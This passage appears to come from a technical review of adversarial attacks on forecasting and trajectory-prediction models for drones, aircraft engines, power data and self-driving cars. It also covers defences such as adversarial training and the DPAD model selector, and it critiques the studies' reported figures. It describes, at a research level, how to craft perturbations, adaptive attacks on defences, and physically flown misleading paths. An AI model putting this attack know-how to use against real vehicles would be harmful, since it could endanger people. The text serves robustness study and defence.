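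For engine 4, the CNN's estimate fell from 132 hours to 97 after FGSM and 78 after BIM, which would bring maintenance forward. The paper's example of an overestimate is unusable because it switches between engine numbers and its percentages do not match its estimates. Engine 17 is a more worrying case. Under attack, the GRU's estimate stayed almost constant until cycle 104 with FGSM and cycle 129 with BIM, and only then began to fall. Mode and Hoque point out that a maintenance engineer could take the flat line for a healthy engine. The operator of an inspection drone with growing structural damage could face the same problem.

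In the aircraft-engine scenario, an attacker attaches a device to the aircraft's CAN bus, the shared wiring that carries data between its electronic units. A US government alert had warned that someone with physical access to certain aircraft could inject false readings this way. The attacks in the experiment also computed the gradient using the engine's correct remaining life, which nobody knows while an engine is in service.

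### Attacks computed on a different model

Mode and Hoque also tested transfer attacks by applying perturbations made for each of their three networks to the others. The table shows how much BIM raised the RMSE on the household power data, with direct attacks in bold.

| Perturbation computed on | Used on CNN | Used on LSTM | Used on GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | **25.9%** | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| LSTM | 16.9% | **22.9%** | 11.2% |
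| GRU | 16.5% | 11.7% | **21.7%** |

Transferred perturbations kept 51% to 83% of the direct attack's effect in the electricity study and 50% to 86% in the engine study. In the engine study, for example, BIM perturbations computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE from 5.83 to 28.45, compared with about 32 for a direct attack. Transfer was weakest between the LSTM and the GRU in both studies, even though these are the two most similar designs. Mode and Hoque do not explain this result.

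On the share-price data, FGSM perturbations computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE by 16.9%, while those computed on the LSTM raised it by 12.9%. An attack with full knowledge of the LSTM should do at least as well as one without that knowledge, so FGSM fell well short of the worst case. The results of attacks computed on the LSTM therefore understate how vulnerable it is.

Transfer would probably be harder against a drone than in these tests. All three networks learned from the same training data, whereas an outsider would have to train the substitute on other flights, perhaps by another type of drone.

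*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* goes further, with an attack that does not use the forecaster at all. The target was a state-space model, a network that carries a running summary of the past from step to step, trained to forecast one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead. The attack exploits such a model's almost linear response to small changes. The paper reports that attacks of this kind caused at least 33% more error than PGD. However, the PGD attack used a small step size, so it may not have been strong.

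### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The engine attacks look more than ten times as damaging as the household power attacks, partly because the engine forecasts had smaller errors before the attack. If an attack pushes every forecast a further 0.2 from the truth, an error of 0.02 becomes eleven times as large, while an error of 0.5 grows by only 40%.

In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) trained seven recurrent and convolutional networks to forecast hourly electricity use across the eastern United States from the previous 23 hours. Without an attack, the RMSE on normalised data was 0.02 to 0.03. FGSM raised it to between 0.22 and 0.28, about 7 to 14 times the original error, whereas the increase in the household study was at most 20%. Their ε was between 0.1 and 0.3, so the budget cannot explain the gap. The likelier reason is that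 a whole region's consumption is smooth and easy to forecast, while one household's jumps whenever someone turns on an oven. The region's original error is therefore smaller, and the same added error is a larger percentage of it. Steady drone flight is also relatively easy to forecast, so even a modest attack on the predictor could raise its error by an alarming percentage.

The choice of test cases also affects the baseline. Limiting the engine test to engines with long histories cut the GRU's unattacked RMSE from 7.62 to 5.77. An attacked RMSE of 17 is 194% above 5.77 but only 123% above 7.62.

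The number of inputs also matters, because small changes add up across them. The LSTM's engine window contained 1,120 numbers (80 × 14), while the household window contained 98 (14 × 7). The engine attack could therefore change many more inputs, and it also used a larger ε.

The ranking of attacks differs between studies. In Galib and Bashyal's power test, FGSM did more damage than PGD and far more than BIM, under which the RMSE was only 0.08 to 0.10. Unequal settings are a more likely cause of BIM's weak result than the one they suggest, because they tuned ε, the step size and the number of steps separately for each attack and model. They suggest that BIM may be weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. On their temperature data, FGSM and BIM gave identical errors for all seven networks. The studies also disagree about which network is weakest. Mode and Hoque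 found the CNN most sensitive, while Galib and Bashyal name the GRU and the plain recurrent network.

### Attacking a stream at chosen moments

These studies attacked every forecast in the test set. *INTARG*, from April 2026, instead alters fewer than 10% of the time steps in a live stream and uses prediction intervals to choose them. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a set probability, such as 90%. The method has four steps:

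1. Train a CNN to forecast the next reading, and estimate a lower limit $q_{lo}$ and an upper limit $q_{hi}$ for it.
2. On data kept back from training, measure how far each true value $y_i$ fell outside its limits:

$$E_i = \max\{q_{lo}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - q_{hi}(x_i)\}$$

3. Move both limits outwards by a high quantile of these distances, so that the intervals contain the truth as often as they should.
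4. As new data arrive, record the width of each interval. If it is among the widest 10% of recent intervals, apply FGSM, BIM or a variant of BIM with momentum.

A wide interval usually means that a model is uncertain, but *INTARG* treats it as a sign of confidence. The paper's own description of the method fits the usual meaning, because the intervals widen when demand is volatile and narrow when it is stable. The attack therefore strikes when the forecaster is least certain, often at peaks in demand. Choosing when to attack may still help an attacker, but the results do not support the claim that confident forecasts are the best targets.

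This matters more because *INTARG* measures error only on the attacked steps. Forecasts with wide intervals tend to be poor even without an attack. If the usual error were 0.05 and the error at peaks were 0.20, scoring only the peaks would show a fourfold increase before the attacker changed anything.

The headline figure of 2.42 times in *INTARG* compares the errors from two attacks on data from 25 homes in Texas. With ε = 0.05, BIM at chosen moments gave an RMSE of 0.241, and BIM without that selection gave 0.100. The figure is not an increase over unattacked forecasts, for which *INTARG* reports no error.

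The results for different budgets suggest that selection explains much of this ratio. In the Texas homes, tripling ε from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error of the selective FGSM attack only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the error of the unselective attack rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends linearly to ε = 0 gives errors of roughly 0.22 and 0.07 with no attack. This estimate is crude because error may not grow linearly with ε, but it implies that the moments chosen by the selective attack were already about three times as hard to forecast without an attack.

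The effect on the whole stream is smaller still. If 10% of forecasts had an RMSE of 0.241 and the rest were perfect, the overall RMSE would be 0.076. For a drone, the timing of the errors may matter more than the overall RMSE, since one bad forecast during a landing could cause an accident. A study would have to compare forecasts for the same moments with and without the attack to show that the attack caused the error.

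*INTARG* also found its selective attacks harder to detect than unselective ones. On household data with ε = 0.05, a detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.165 for selective FGSM and 0.369 for unselective FGSM. The detector still caught a large share of the attacks, but it also flagged many clean readings. That would fit the same explanation, since volatile periods look unusual even without tampering.

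### Are newer forecasters more robust?

Newer forecasters as a group are no more robust than older ones. Some withstand attacks that cause large errors in others with equal accuracy on clean data, so that accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* tested four recent models, including the Transformer-based iTransformer. Each forecast the next 96 values from the last 96. The attacker could change a reading by up to 10% of its value, but had to make the same change in every window that contained it. The attack chose that change by adding up the reading's slopes over all those windows. On electricity consumption, iTransformer was the most accurate of the four models, but its mean squared error also rose the most, by 55.6% compared with 15% to 24% for the others. On data from power-grid transformers, its error rose the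 least, by 8.1%. Squaring inflates these percentages relative to the RMSE results above, since a 55.6% rise in mean squared error is a 25% rise in RMSE.

Perturbations also transferred less reliably than in 2020. On electricity consumption, direct attacks raised mean squared error by 25.7% on average, compared with 8.0% for transferred ones. On road traffic data, some transferred perturbations reduced the error. For example, PGD perturbations computed on a convolutional model reduced the error of a recurrent one by 3.4%.

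Foundation models for time series learn from thousands of series, so that they can forecast a new one without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* attacked six of them in 2025 with PGD and with SimBA, which needs no access to the model's parameters. SimBA tries random changes and keeps those that make the forecast worse. The results for electricity data, averaged over 16 budgets, were:

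| Model | Error without attack | Increase under PGD | Increase under SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.27 | 2,725% | 145% |
| Moirai | 0.27 | 31% | 6% |
| TimeMoE | 0.28 | 19% | 37% |
| UniTS | 0.28 | 18% | 0% |
| Chronos | 0.28 | not tested | 5% |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.34 | not tested | 53% |

TimesFM and UniTS were almost equally accurate, yet PGD raised TimesFM's error about 150 times as much as UniTS's. SimBA raised TimeMoE's error more than PGD did, despite using less information about the model. This suggests that TimeMoE appears robust to PGD because the gates that route data through it make its gradient misleading, not because the model is safe. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort readings into discrete bins, which blocks ordinary gradient attacks, so their results are weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who gets around the binning. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models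 Deployment-Ready?* also scales the attack budget to the variance of the input, which is unusual and affects the size of the error increases. Variance is in squared units, so unless the data are standardised first, switching from kilowatts to watts would change how large an attack the budget allows.

Results for forecasters built on large language models are also mixed. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* concludes that they are less robust than conventional networks. On electricity-transformer data, changing the data by 2% of its mean raised the mean squared error of a GPT-4-based forecaster from 0.071 to 0.083, and that of iTransformer, a conventional network, from 0.071 to 0.075. But the error of TimeGPT, which was pretrained on time series rather than text, rose only from 0.059 to 0.060.

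*TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, such as a broken relationship between channels, rather than adversarial changes. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the most accurate on clean data but had the three largest errors on faulty data. A plausible reason is that pretraining biases these models toward regular, smooth series, and the bias persists when the data no longer fit that pattern. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares several models, including the successors Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0, but it defines robustness as accuracy on data that the models did not see in training, not as resistance to attack.

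In the 2025 foundation-model tests, larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, although the smaller version of TimesFM was an exception. Lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings improved accuracy on clean data, but when PGD altered half of the readings, the error was more than seven times higher with the longer window. The most sensitive readings were usually the latest. A drone predictor with a window of five readings gives an attacker far fewer numbers to change, but nearly all of them are recent.

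## A delivery-drone predictor under mixed attacks, and its defence

*DPAD* (Distribution-Driven Perturbation-Adaptive Defense), published in the journal *Drones* in November 2025, is the study closest to an attack on a drone's own state predictor. Bo Xu and nine colleagues built a system that estimates how strongly an attacker has altered the flight readings, then picks a forecasting model to suit. On the UAV_Delivery dataset, the system cut forecast errors under attack by about 80%, kept high accuracy on unaltered data and took 2.744 milliseconds per sample.

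The abstract gives too little detail to judge these results. It describes the task as trajectory and state prediction, but does not name the predicted quantities or the type of network. It also does not specify the attacks, their budgets, or the errors with and without the defence. The title's term "hybrid adversarial attacks" is undefined, and could mean that different attacks altered different windows, that several attacks altered the same window, or that the strength varied.

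The origin of UAV_Delivery is also unclear. The name would suit the public data that Rodrigues, Patrikar and colleagues (2021) describe in *In flight positional and energy use data set*, but the abstract doesn't connect the two. Rodrigues and colleagues flew a small delivery quadcopter 209 times, for 10 hours and 45 minutes in total, and varied its speed, payload and cruising altitude. They recorded its motion, the wind and its power consumption. A fair test on such data keeps whole flights out of training, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings.

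### Adversarial training and its cost

The keywords of *DPAD* include "adversarial training" and "model ensemble", so its defence models are probably networks trained on attacked data. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that makes the loss largest for a network f with weights θ. A few steps of PGD approximate this change. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the altered inputs paired with the correct answers. Each weight update makes the old perturbations out of date, so training has to compute new ones. With ten PGD steps, every update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

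The altitude predictor from earlier shows why the result can be less accurate on clean data. Suppose that training can adjust a single number k, between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{y} = x_2 + k(x_2 - x_1)$$

With k = 1, the predictor assumes that the climb will continue, as before. With k = 0, it assumes that the drone will stay at its latest altitude. The readings are again 10.0 m and 10.2 m, and the drone reaches 10.5 m, so the error without an attack is 0.3 − 0.2k. An attacker who can change each reading by ε can add ε(1 + 2k) to that. The worst-case error is therefore:

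$$0.3 + \varepsilon - k(0.2 - 2\varepsilon)$$

A larger k reduces this error if ε is below 0.1 m, so adversarial training on this example would give k = 1 in that case and k = 0 if ε is above 0.1 m.

| Attack size ε | Error with k = 1 | Error with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.70 m | 0.50 m |

Training for ε = 0.2 m cuts the error under an attack of that size from 0.7 m to 0.5 m, but it triples the error when there is no attack and also increases it under weak attacks. A neural network's many additional weights can allow a better compromise, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

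The choice of ε in training therefore matters a great deal. *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification* (2024) argues that using the same perturbation size for every training example harms accuracy on clean data and limits robustness. It instead sets the size for each image based on its distance from the boundary between classes. A forecaster has no such boundary, so this method would need a new rule for choosing the size.

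Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) took an ordinarily trained network that helps align a device in a particle accelerator and trained it further on PGD attacks. Accuracy under attack rose by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the attack size, and clean accuracy rose by 0.4%. The paper's explanation is that the training data were sparse, so the attacked examples also served as extra data. The same might happen with drone datasets, which are often small.

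Adversarial training also adds computing time. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) replaced the attacks in training with data alterations that need less computation, and combined several of the resulting models. This improved both clean accuracy and robustness, and training took 29% as long as PGD-based adversarial training on the same network. However, the models were classifiers, not forecasters.

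### Forecasters trained on attacked data

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) give detailed error figures, which the abstract of *DPAD* does not. They trained one LSTM to forecast daily electricity use from the household data Mode and Hoque used in their attacks, and another to estimate how many days remained before a hard disk would fail. They attacked both with FGSM and BIM and then tried two defences.

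The simpler defence added examples attacked at several strengths to the training data. The other, called model hardening, ran each training step twice. The first pass was normal. In the second, the software perturbed the gradients inside each layer by either a fixed or a random amount before updating the weights again.

The RMSEs for BIM, on normalised data, were:

| Model and test | Electricity | Hard disks |
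|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 0.0764 | 0.0715 |
| Original, attacked (average over five budgets) | 0.2907 | 0.2487 |
| Adversarially trained, no attack | 0.0802 | 0.0129 |
| Adversarially trained, attacked | 0.0949 | 0.0130 |
| Hardened by a fixed amount, attacked | 0.0985 | 0.0926 |
| Hardened by a random amount, attacked | 0.1010 | 0.0455 |

Krishan and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced the error by 72.41% for electricity and 94.81% for hard disks. Those percentages match a comparison between the original model under attack and the adversarially trained model on clean data. When both models are under attack, the reduction is about 67% for electricity and almost unchanged for hard disks. The adversarially trained model's electricity error under attack was still 24% above the original model's error without an attack.

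The hard-disk result looks almost too good, because adversarial training cut the error by 82% on clean data, where there are no attacks to resist. The original network was probably undertrained, and the added examples gave it more to learn from. A fairer comparison would give the undefended network the same amount of extra training on unattacked data.

The attack also barely affected the new hard-disk network, whose error rose only from 0.0129 to 0.0130. One possible reason is that the perturbations were computed against the original network. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls this a static test because it reuses existing perturbations. In a targeted test, the attacker computes new ones against the model being tested. A defended model can do well on a static test merely because it is now vulnerable to different perturbations.

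Hardening with FGSM did worse than no defence in one case. On the hard-disk data, it gave RMSEs of 0.142 and 0.146, whereas the original network's error under the weakest FGSM attack was 0.124. Krishan and colleagues attribute this to training with an average strength of 7, on a scale from 0 to 255, which did not prepare the network for an attack of strength 3. The altitude predictor with k = 0 has the same problem in the row for 0.05 m. For future work, Krishan and colleagues proposed a model that would infer the attacker's range of ε from how far the predictions deviate.

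### How the system chooses a model

*DPAD* does something similar, but it estimates the attack's strength with the help of the distribution of the data. The method starts with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a dataset as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Each cluster j has a centre μⱼ, a spread Σⱼ and a share πⱼ of the data. For a delivery drone, one cluster might cover hovering, another level cruising and another descent. The formula gives every new window a density p(x), which is high for common kinds of flight and low for rare ones. It also gives the probability that the window belongs to each cluster. Quantities like these are natural extra features to add to the sensor readings, although the abstract does not list the features the system uses.

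The extra features can help because an attack may leave each reading plausible but make the combination unusual. Altitudes of 10.1 m and 10.2 m are both ordinary, but a drone in a steady climb rarely alternates between them. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that FGSM gives a forecasting series this sawtooth shape. A larger attack makes the swings larger and the density under the mixture model lower. However, strong gusts or an unfamiliar payload would also lower the density, and the mixture model alone cannot tell these from an attack.

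A second model estimates the strength of the perturbation from the readings and the added features. To learn this, it presumably needs examples attacked at known strengths. The system then uses the estimate to send the window either to one of several defence sub-models or to the original model. Because the original model has not lost accuracy through adversarial training, the system can keep high accuracy on clean data.

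In the altitude example, a perfect selector would use k = 1 for attacks below 0.1 m and k = 0 for stronger ones, which would give the smaller error in every row of the table. An imperfect selector would lose some of this benefit, and most of the loss may come in normal flight, since few flights are under attack. If it sent 10% of clean windows to the predictor with k = 0, the average clean error would rise from 0.10 m to 0.12 m.

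Other work has moved away from a single fixed defence for the same reason. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) adds a switching mechanism to a drone's navigation software, because methods designed for a fixed perturbation generalise poorly to other conditions. In forecasting, Ilbert and colleagues (2023) compare a hybrid defence for telecom data with two kinds of adversarial training, at budgets from 0.1 to 0.4. They describe the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as a longstanding problem, and *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) still lists it as a key challenge.

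### Reading the reported figures

The R² of 0.943 is for the estimates of attack strength and doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the flight forecasts. Without the mixture-model features, it was 0.685. R² is 1 minus the unexplained share of the variance, so adding these features cut that share from 31.5% to 5.7% and reduced the typical error of the estimate by a factor of about 2.3.

If the attack strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, for example, the RMSE of the estimate would fall from about 0.032 to 0.014. That is accurate enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one, but not a very weak attack from none. R² also depends on the attack strengths tested, because a wide range gives a higher R² than a narrow one even if the estimates are equally far off.

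An 80% cut in forecast error under attack may still leave the error well above its normal level. If a position forecast is normally wrong by 0.5 m and an attack makes it wrong by 5 m, the defence would reduce the error to 1 m, twice the normal error. An 80% cut would bring the error back to normal only if the attack had multiplied it by exactly five.

If the 80% refers to mean squared error, the RMSE fell by only 55%. The abstract gives the reduction as "about 80%", but the paper's highlights give it as "up to 80%", which normally means the best case rather than the average.

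The system takes 2.744 milliseconds per sample. That would be fast enough for a drone that takes a reading every 10 milliseconds, if the time was measured on a computer like the one on board. The abstract does not name the hardware. If the measurement came from a workstation ten times as fast as the drone's computer, each forecast would take about 27 milliseconds in flight, and two newer readings would arrive before it was ready. That would still be fast enough for a predictor that runs ten times a second.

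Researchers can also get a low time per sample by processing many windows together and dividing the total time by the number of windows, but a drone can't do this with readings that have not yet arrived. Tariq and colleagues advise matching hardware, workload and test procedure before comparing inference times between studies. They also warn that a model validated on one onboard computer may perform differently on another.

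### An attacker who knows about the defence

*Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the details of any defence as well as the model. For *DPAD*, this would include the mixture model, the strength estimator and the selection rule. It is unclear from the abstract whether the attacks in the experiments used any of this knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's success against defensive distillation is a reason to test *DPAD* against attacks that do.

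Running PGD on the whole system would not be enough. The selector jumps from one model to another, so a tiny change in the readings usually has no effect on its choice, and the gradient shows the attacker no way to influence it. An attack that takes the selector into account could instead try each model in turn:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_j(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) = j$$

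Here s is the selector and j is the model the attacker wants it to choose. The attacker solves this for every j and keeps the most damaging result. If the strength estimator is a neural network, its output changes smoothly, so the attacker can use its gradient to push the estimate into the range that selects model j.

For the altitude predictor, the worst outcome would be if the estimator estimated a 0.2 m attack as 0.05 m. The selector would then choose k = 1, and the error would be 0.7 m, the same as with no defence. An attacker could also disturb normal readings just enough to make the selector choose k = 0 unnecessarily.

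The defence could still be useful, because the need to deceive the estimator limits which perturbations the attacker can use. The perturbation that causes the 0.7 m error lowers one reading and raises the other, which turns a climb into a descent. If that looks too unusual to pass as a weak attack, the attacker might have to lower both readings by 0.2 m. This would keep the climb's normal shape, but the error with k = 1 would be only 0.3 m. The benefit to a real system would have to be measured, and it depends on how easily the system's estimator can be fooled.

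The attacker may also use a method absent from the estimator's training. Xiao and colleagues study attacks that change only a few critical readings in each window. One such attack, nVITA, finds these readings by trial and error and may need thousands of attempts. They trained a small convolutional network to imitate its results with far fewer queries to the target. In a window of 50 numbers, changing one number by 0.2 produces a perturbation with the same Euclidean length as an FGSM attack with ε = 0.028, so an estimator trained on FGSM might rate it as very weak. But the effect can be large if the changed reading is the latest one. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.2 m moves the original altitude forecast by 0.4 m, two-thirds of the shift FGSM causes by changing both readings.

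Bo Xu had already led work on another attack that would be a good test of *DPAD*. *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series Regression Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to choose perturbations whose damage builds up over time. The attack needs only the target model's outputs, not its gradients, and it outperformed FGSM, PGD and CW on NASA aircraft-engine data. It also remained effective against models trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, but this advantage shrank under "hybrid adversarial training". If "hybrid" means training on several attacks, and *DPAD* trained its sub-models that way, they might have some protection against this attack. The *DPAD* abstract does not mention such a test.

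*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training an image classifier against one type of perturbation may not protect it against another, and sometimes makes it more vulnerable. A forecaster defended against small changes to every reading could similarly remain weak against one large change. The paper recommends testing a wide range of perturbation sizes, since testing only a few can mislead.

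How a study combines the results for several attacks also affects its headline figure. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) contrasts the average error over the types of attack with the error when the attacker picks the worst type for each input. For n sets of allowed changes S₁ to Sₙ, and with forecast loss in place of the paper's classification error, the two measures are:

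$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S_i} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

$$R_{\text{max}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

If a defence leaves errors of 0.2 m, 0.2 m and 0.8 m under three attacks, the average error is 0.4 m, but an attacker who can choose among them will cause an error of at least 0.8 m. The paper describes the worst case as the more natural measure for security. If the 80% reduction in *DPAD* is an average over a mixture of attacks, an attacker could cause larger errors by using only the most effective one.

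In their 2026 review of 57 studies on deep learning for drone security, Tariq and colleagues conclude that gains against adversarial attacks depend on the type of attack, how researchers generated the perturbations and the test setting. A defence that works well in one simulation may not perform as well with other sensors or on other missions. For example, a delivery drone spends much of its flight cruising between two points, whereas an inspection drone may hover close to a structure in turbulent air. A mixture model fitted to delivery flights could assign a low density to unaltered windows from the inspection drone, and the selector might then use a defence model when the original would have been more accurate.

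## Attacks on models that predict the paths of aircraft and vehicles

A drone that shares its airspace needs to forecast other aircraft's paths as well as its own. To forecast another aircraft's path, the model uses that aircraft's recent positions, which come from its radio broadcasts or from the observing drone's cameras, radar or laser scanner. An attacker can mislead the model by altering the recorded track, for example by editing stored data or broadcasting false positions. The attacker can also fly a real aircraft along a slightly unusual path that causes a wrong forecast even though every recorded position is true.

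Flying the misleading path requires no break-in to the observer's sensors or data link, but the path has to respect the aircraft's limits on speed, acceleration and turning. These limits are stricter than they may seem. Suppose that a drone flies in a straight line at constant speed, and an attack moves one recorded position sideways by a distance d. To pass through that point and return to the line, the drone would need a sideways acceleration of about:

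$$a = \frac{2d}{\Delta t^2}$$

Δt is the time between readings. A shift of 0.2 m requires an acceleration of only 1.6 m/s² at two readings per second, but 40 m/s² at ten, which is about four times the acceleration of gravity and more than most drones could manage.

### Measuring the error in a predicted path

Studies of path prediction mostly use two measures. For T forecast positions $\hat{p}_t$ and true positions $p_t$, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are:

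$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat{p}_t - p_t\| \qquad \text{FDE} = \|\hat{p}_T - p_T\|$$

If a four-step forecast is wrong by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m, the average displacement error (ADE) is 1.25 m and the final displacement error (FDE) is 2 m. Neither measure shows the direction of the error. A forecast that puts another drone 2 m too high scores the same as one that puts it 2 m too low, even if only one of them leads to a collision. Some attacks therefore maximise the average error in a chosen direction.

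Both measures also assume that the true path is known. Editing a record doesn't change the aircraft's future path, so the forecast can be compared with it directly. But when an attacker flies differently, the future path changes too, and a forecast that looks wrong against the old path may be correct for the new one.

### Six aircraft models and a 100% fooling rate

A 2020 study in the journal *Aerospace* tested six models, ranging from logistic regression to an LSTM, on a public US air traffic dataset with 1,676 flights. Each model took an aircraft's latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and time and predicted its next latitude, longitude, altitude and time. FGSM attacks succeeded against all six in 100% of cases.

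These outputs are coordinates rather than classes, so the study counted an attack as successful when the output left a tolerance band around the correct value. The 100% success rate means little without the width of that band. For a related optimisation attack, the study lists average output changes of 59 to 207, depending on the model. These figures appear to combine position, altitude and time, so they don't show how many metres off course the forecasts were. The study also gives each model a "prediction confidence" of 0.73 to 0.91, which, like the success rate, is a measure meant for classifiers.

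The same objection applies to the transfer results, in which 78% to 98% of the altered samples made for one model also fooled another. The study concludes that conventional models resist attack better than deep networks, but the fooling rate was 100% for every model, which can't support that conclusion. After adversarial training, the fooling rates fell to between 73% and 86%, and logistic regression, the simplest of the six models, was the easiest to fool.

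A simple classifier distinguished attacked samples from clean and randomly noisy ones with 84% to 88% accuracy, based on how far each sample lay from its neighbours in the data. The attack altered records without checking whether an aircraft could have flown that way, which may have made the attacked samples easier to detect.

### The UAS-S4 flight-dynamics model

Two of the researchers behind the 2020 test later attacked a model of a drone's response to its controls. Hashemi and Botez (2023), in *A Novel Flight Dynamics Modeling Using Robust Support Vector Regression*, studied the UAS-S4 Ehecatl, a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 4.2 m and a maximum take-off weight of 80 kg. Near any steady flight condition, a linear equation describes its motion:

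$$\dot{X} = AX + B\delta$$

The model predicts two matrices, A and B, from the drone's altitude, speed and mass. A describes how the drone's state, X, changes on its own, and B describes how the control inputs, δ, affect it. The training data came from 216 known flight conditions, which Hashemi and Botez expanded to 3,642 by interpolation and extrapolation.

Hashemi and Botez used support vector regression, which is not deep learning. It predicts a value from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and selected training examples. With the Gaussian similarity function they chose, this sum varies smoothly with the input, so it has a gradient, which is enough to apply FGSM.

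A controller used the predicted matrices to calculate commands for the drone's control surfaces. In simulation, the attack made the model predict the wrong matrices, and the controller failed to bring the drone to the requested angles. Retraining on an equal mix of clean and attacked samples prevented the failure. The table compares both versions of the model with the older method of storing the 216 local models and selecting the one that matches the current flight condition. Rise time is how long the drone takes to approach a newly requested angle, so lower is better.

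| Model used by the controller | Pitch rise time | Roll rise time | Yaw rise time | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored local models | 5.63 s | 4.29 s | 4.81 s | Pass |
| Support vector regression | 4.87 s | 3.74 s | 4.24 s | Fail |
| Retrained support vector regression | 5.29 s | 4.05 s | 4.56 s | Pass |

Across 120 flight conditions at the edges of the stored models' ranges, the original regression model shortened the average rise time by 12% to 14%, and the retrained one by 5% to 6%. Retraining the model to protect against the attack therefore removed more than half of the benefit of using a learned model.

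A pass or fail result doesn't show how large the attack had to be. The model has only three inputs, and an altitude reading that is wrong by 20 m is much easier to miss than one that is wrong by 2,000 m. The stored models also have no gradient for FGSM to follow, so their passing result is little evidence of how they would handle other attacks. False altitude or speed readings could still make the controller use the wrong stored model.

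### Driving a car so that others misread it

Research on self-driving cars has gone further with attacks that use real movement. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who drives near a self-driving car along a path computed to mislead its predictor. The paper tests three neural networks on 100 scenes from each of three sets of recorded traffic.

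The attack could move each past position by up to 1 m, which keeps a car of normal width inside its lane if it starts in the centre. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data. If a change broke any of these limits, the software scaled the whole change down until it met them. The attack tried to maximise the ADE, the FDE, or the error to the left, right, front or rear.

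On average, the attacks raised the ADE by 167% and the FDE by 150%. In 62% of cases, the average error in the chosen direction was more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, which is enough to make a car seem about to change lanes. In one simulated scene, the attacker's car stayed within 0.5 m of its normal path, but the model predicted that it would cut in. The self-driving car's planner then planned to brake at 12 m/s², harder than its software allows in normal driving.

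The most accurate model on clean data was not the most robust. On city traffic from the Apolloscape dataset, an attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) of Trajectron++ from 1.31 m to 7.11 m, and that of FQA, a simpler network, from 2.37 m to 5.64 m. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect.

The average sideways error on the Apolloscape data fell from 2.49 m when the attack targeted one forecast to 0.95 m when a single path had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. The cause is the same as in the altitude example, where one false reading had to work in several overlapping windows. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes such attacks as fading over time, because normal stretches of the track fill more of the input window. It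 discusses an alternative in which the attacker places objects near a parked car, so that the observer's laser scanner gives the wrong position for the car and the tracking software detects movement that never happened.

Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, gave the attacker more control. Their attack chooses a false future path $y_t$ and looks for changes to the past track that bring the forecast close to it:

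$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, \|\hat{p}_t(x+\delta) - y_t\|$$

The weights $w_t$ increase over time, because the attacker usually cares most about where the vehicle seems to end up. The attack used Zhang and colleagues' limits on position, speed and acceleration. In tests of two networks on two city datasets, the false paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 m from the real ones, and the attacked forecasts came within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the false paths. With random noise instead of the attack, the forecasts were 1.0 to 2.3 m from the false paths.

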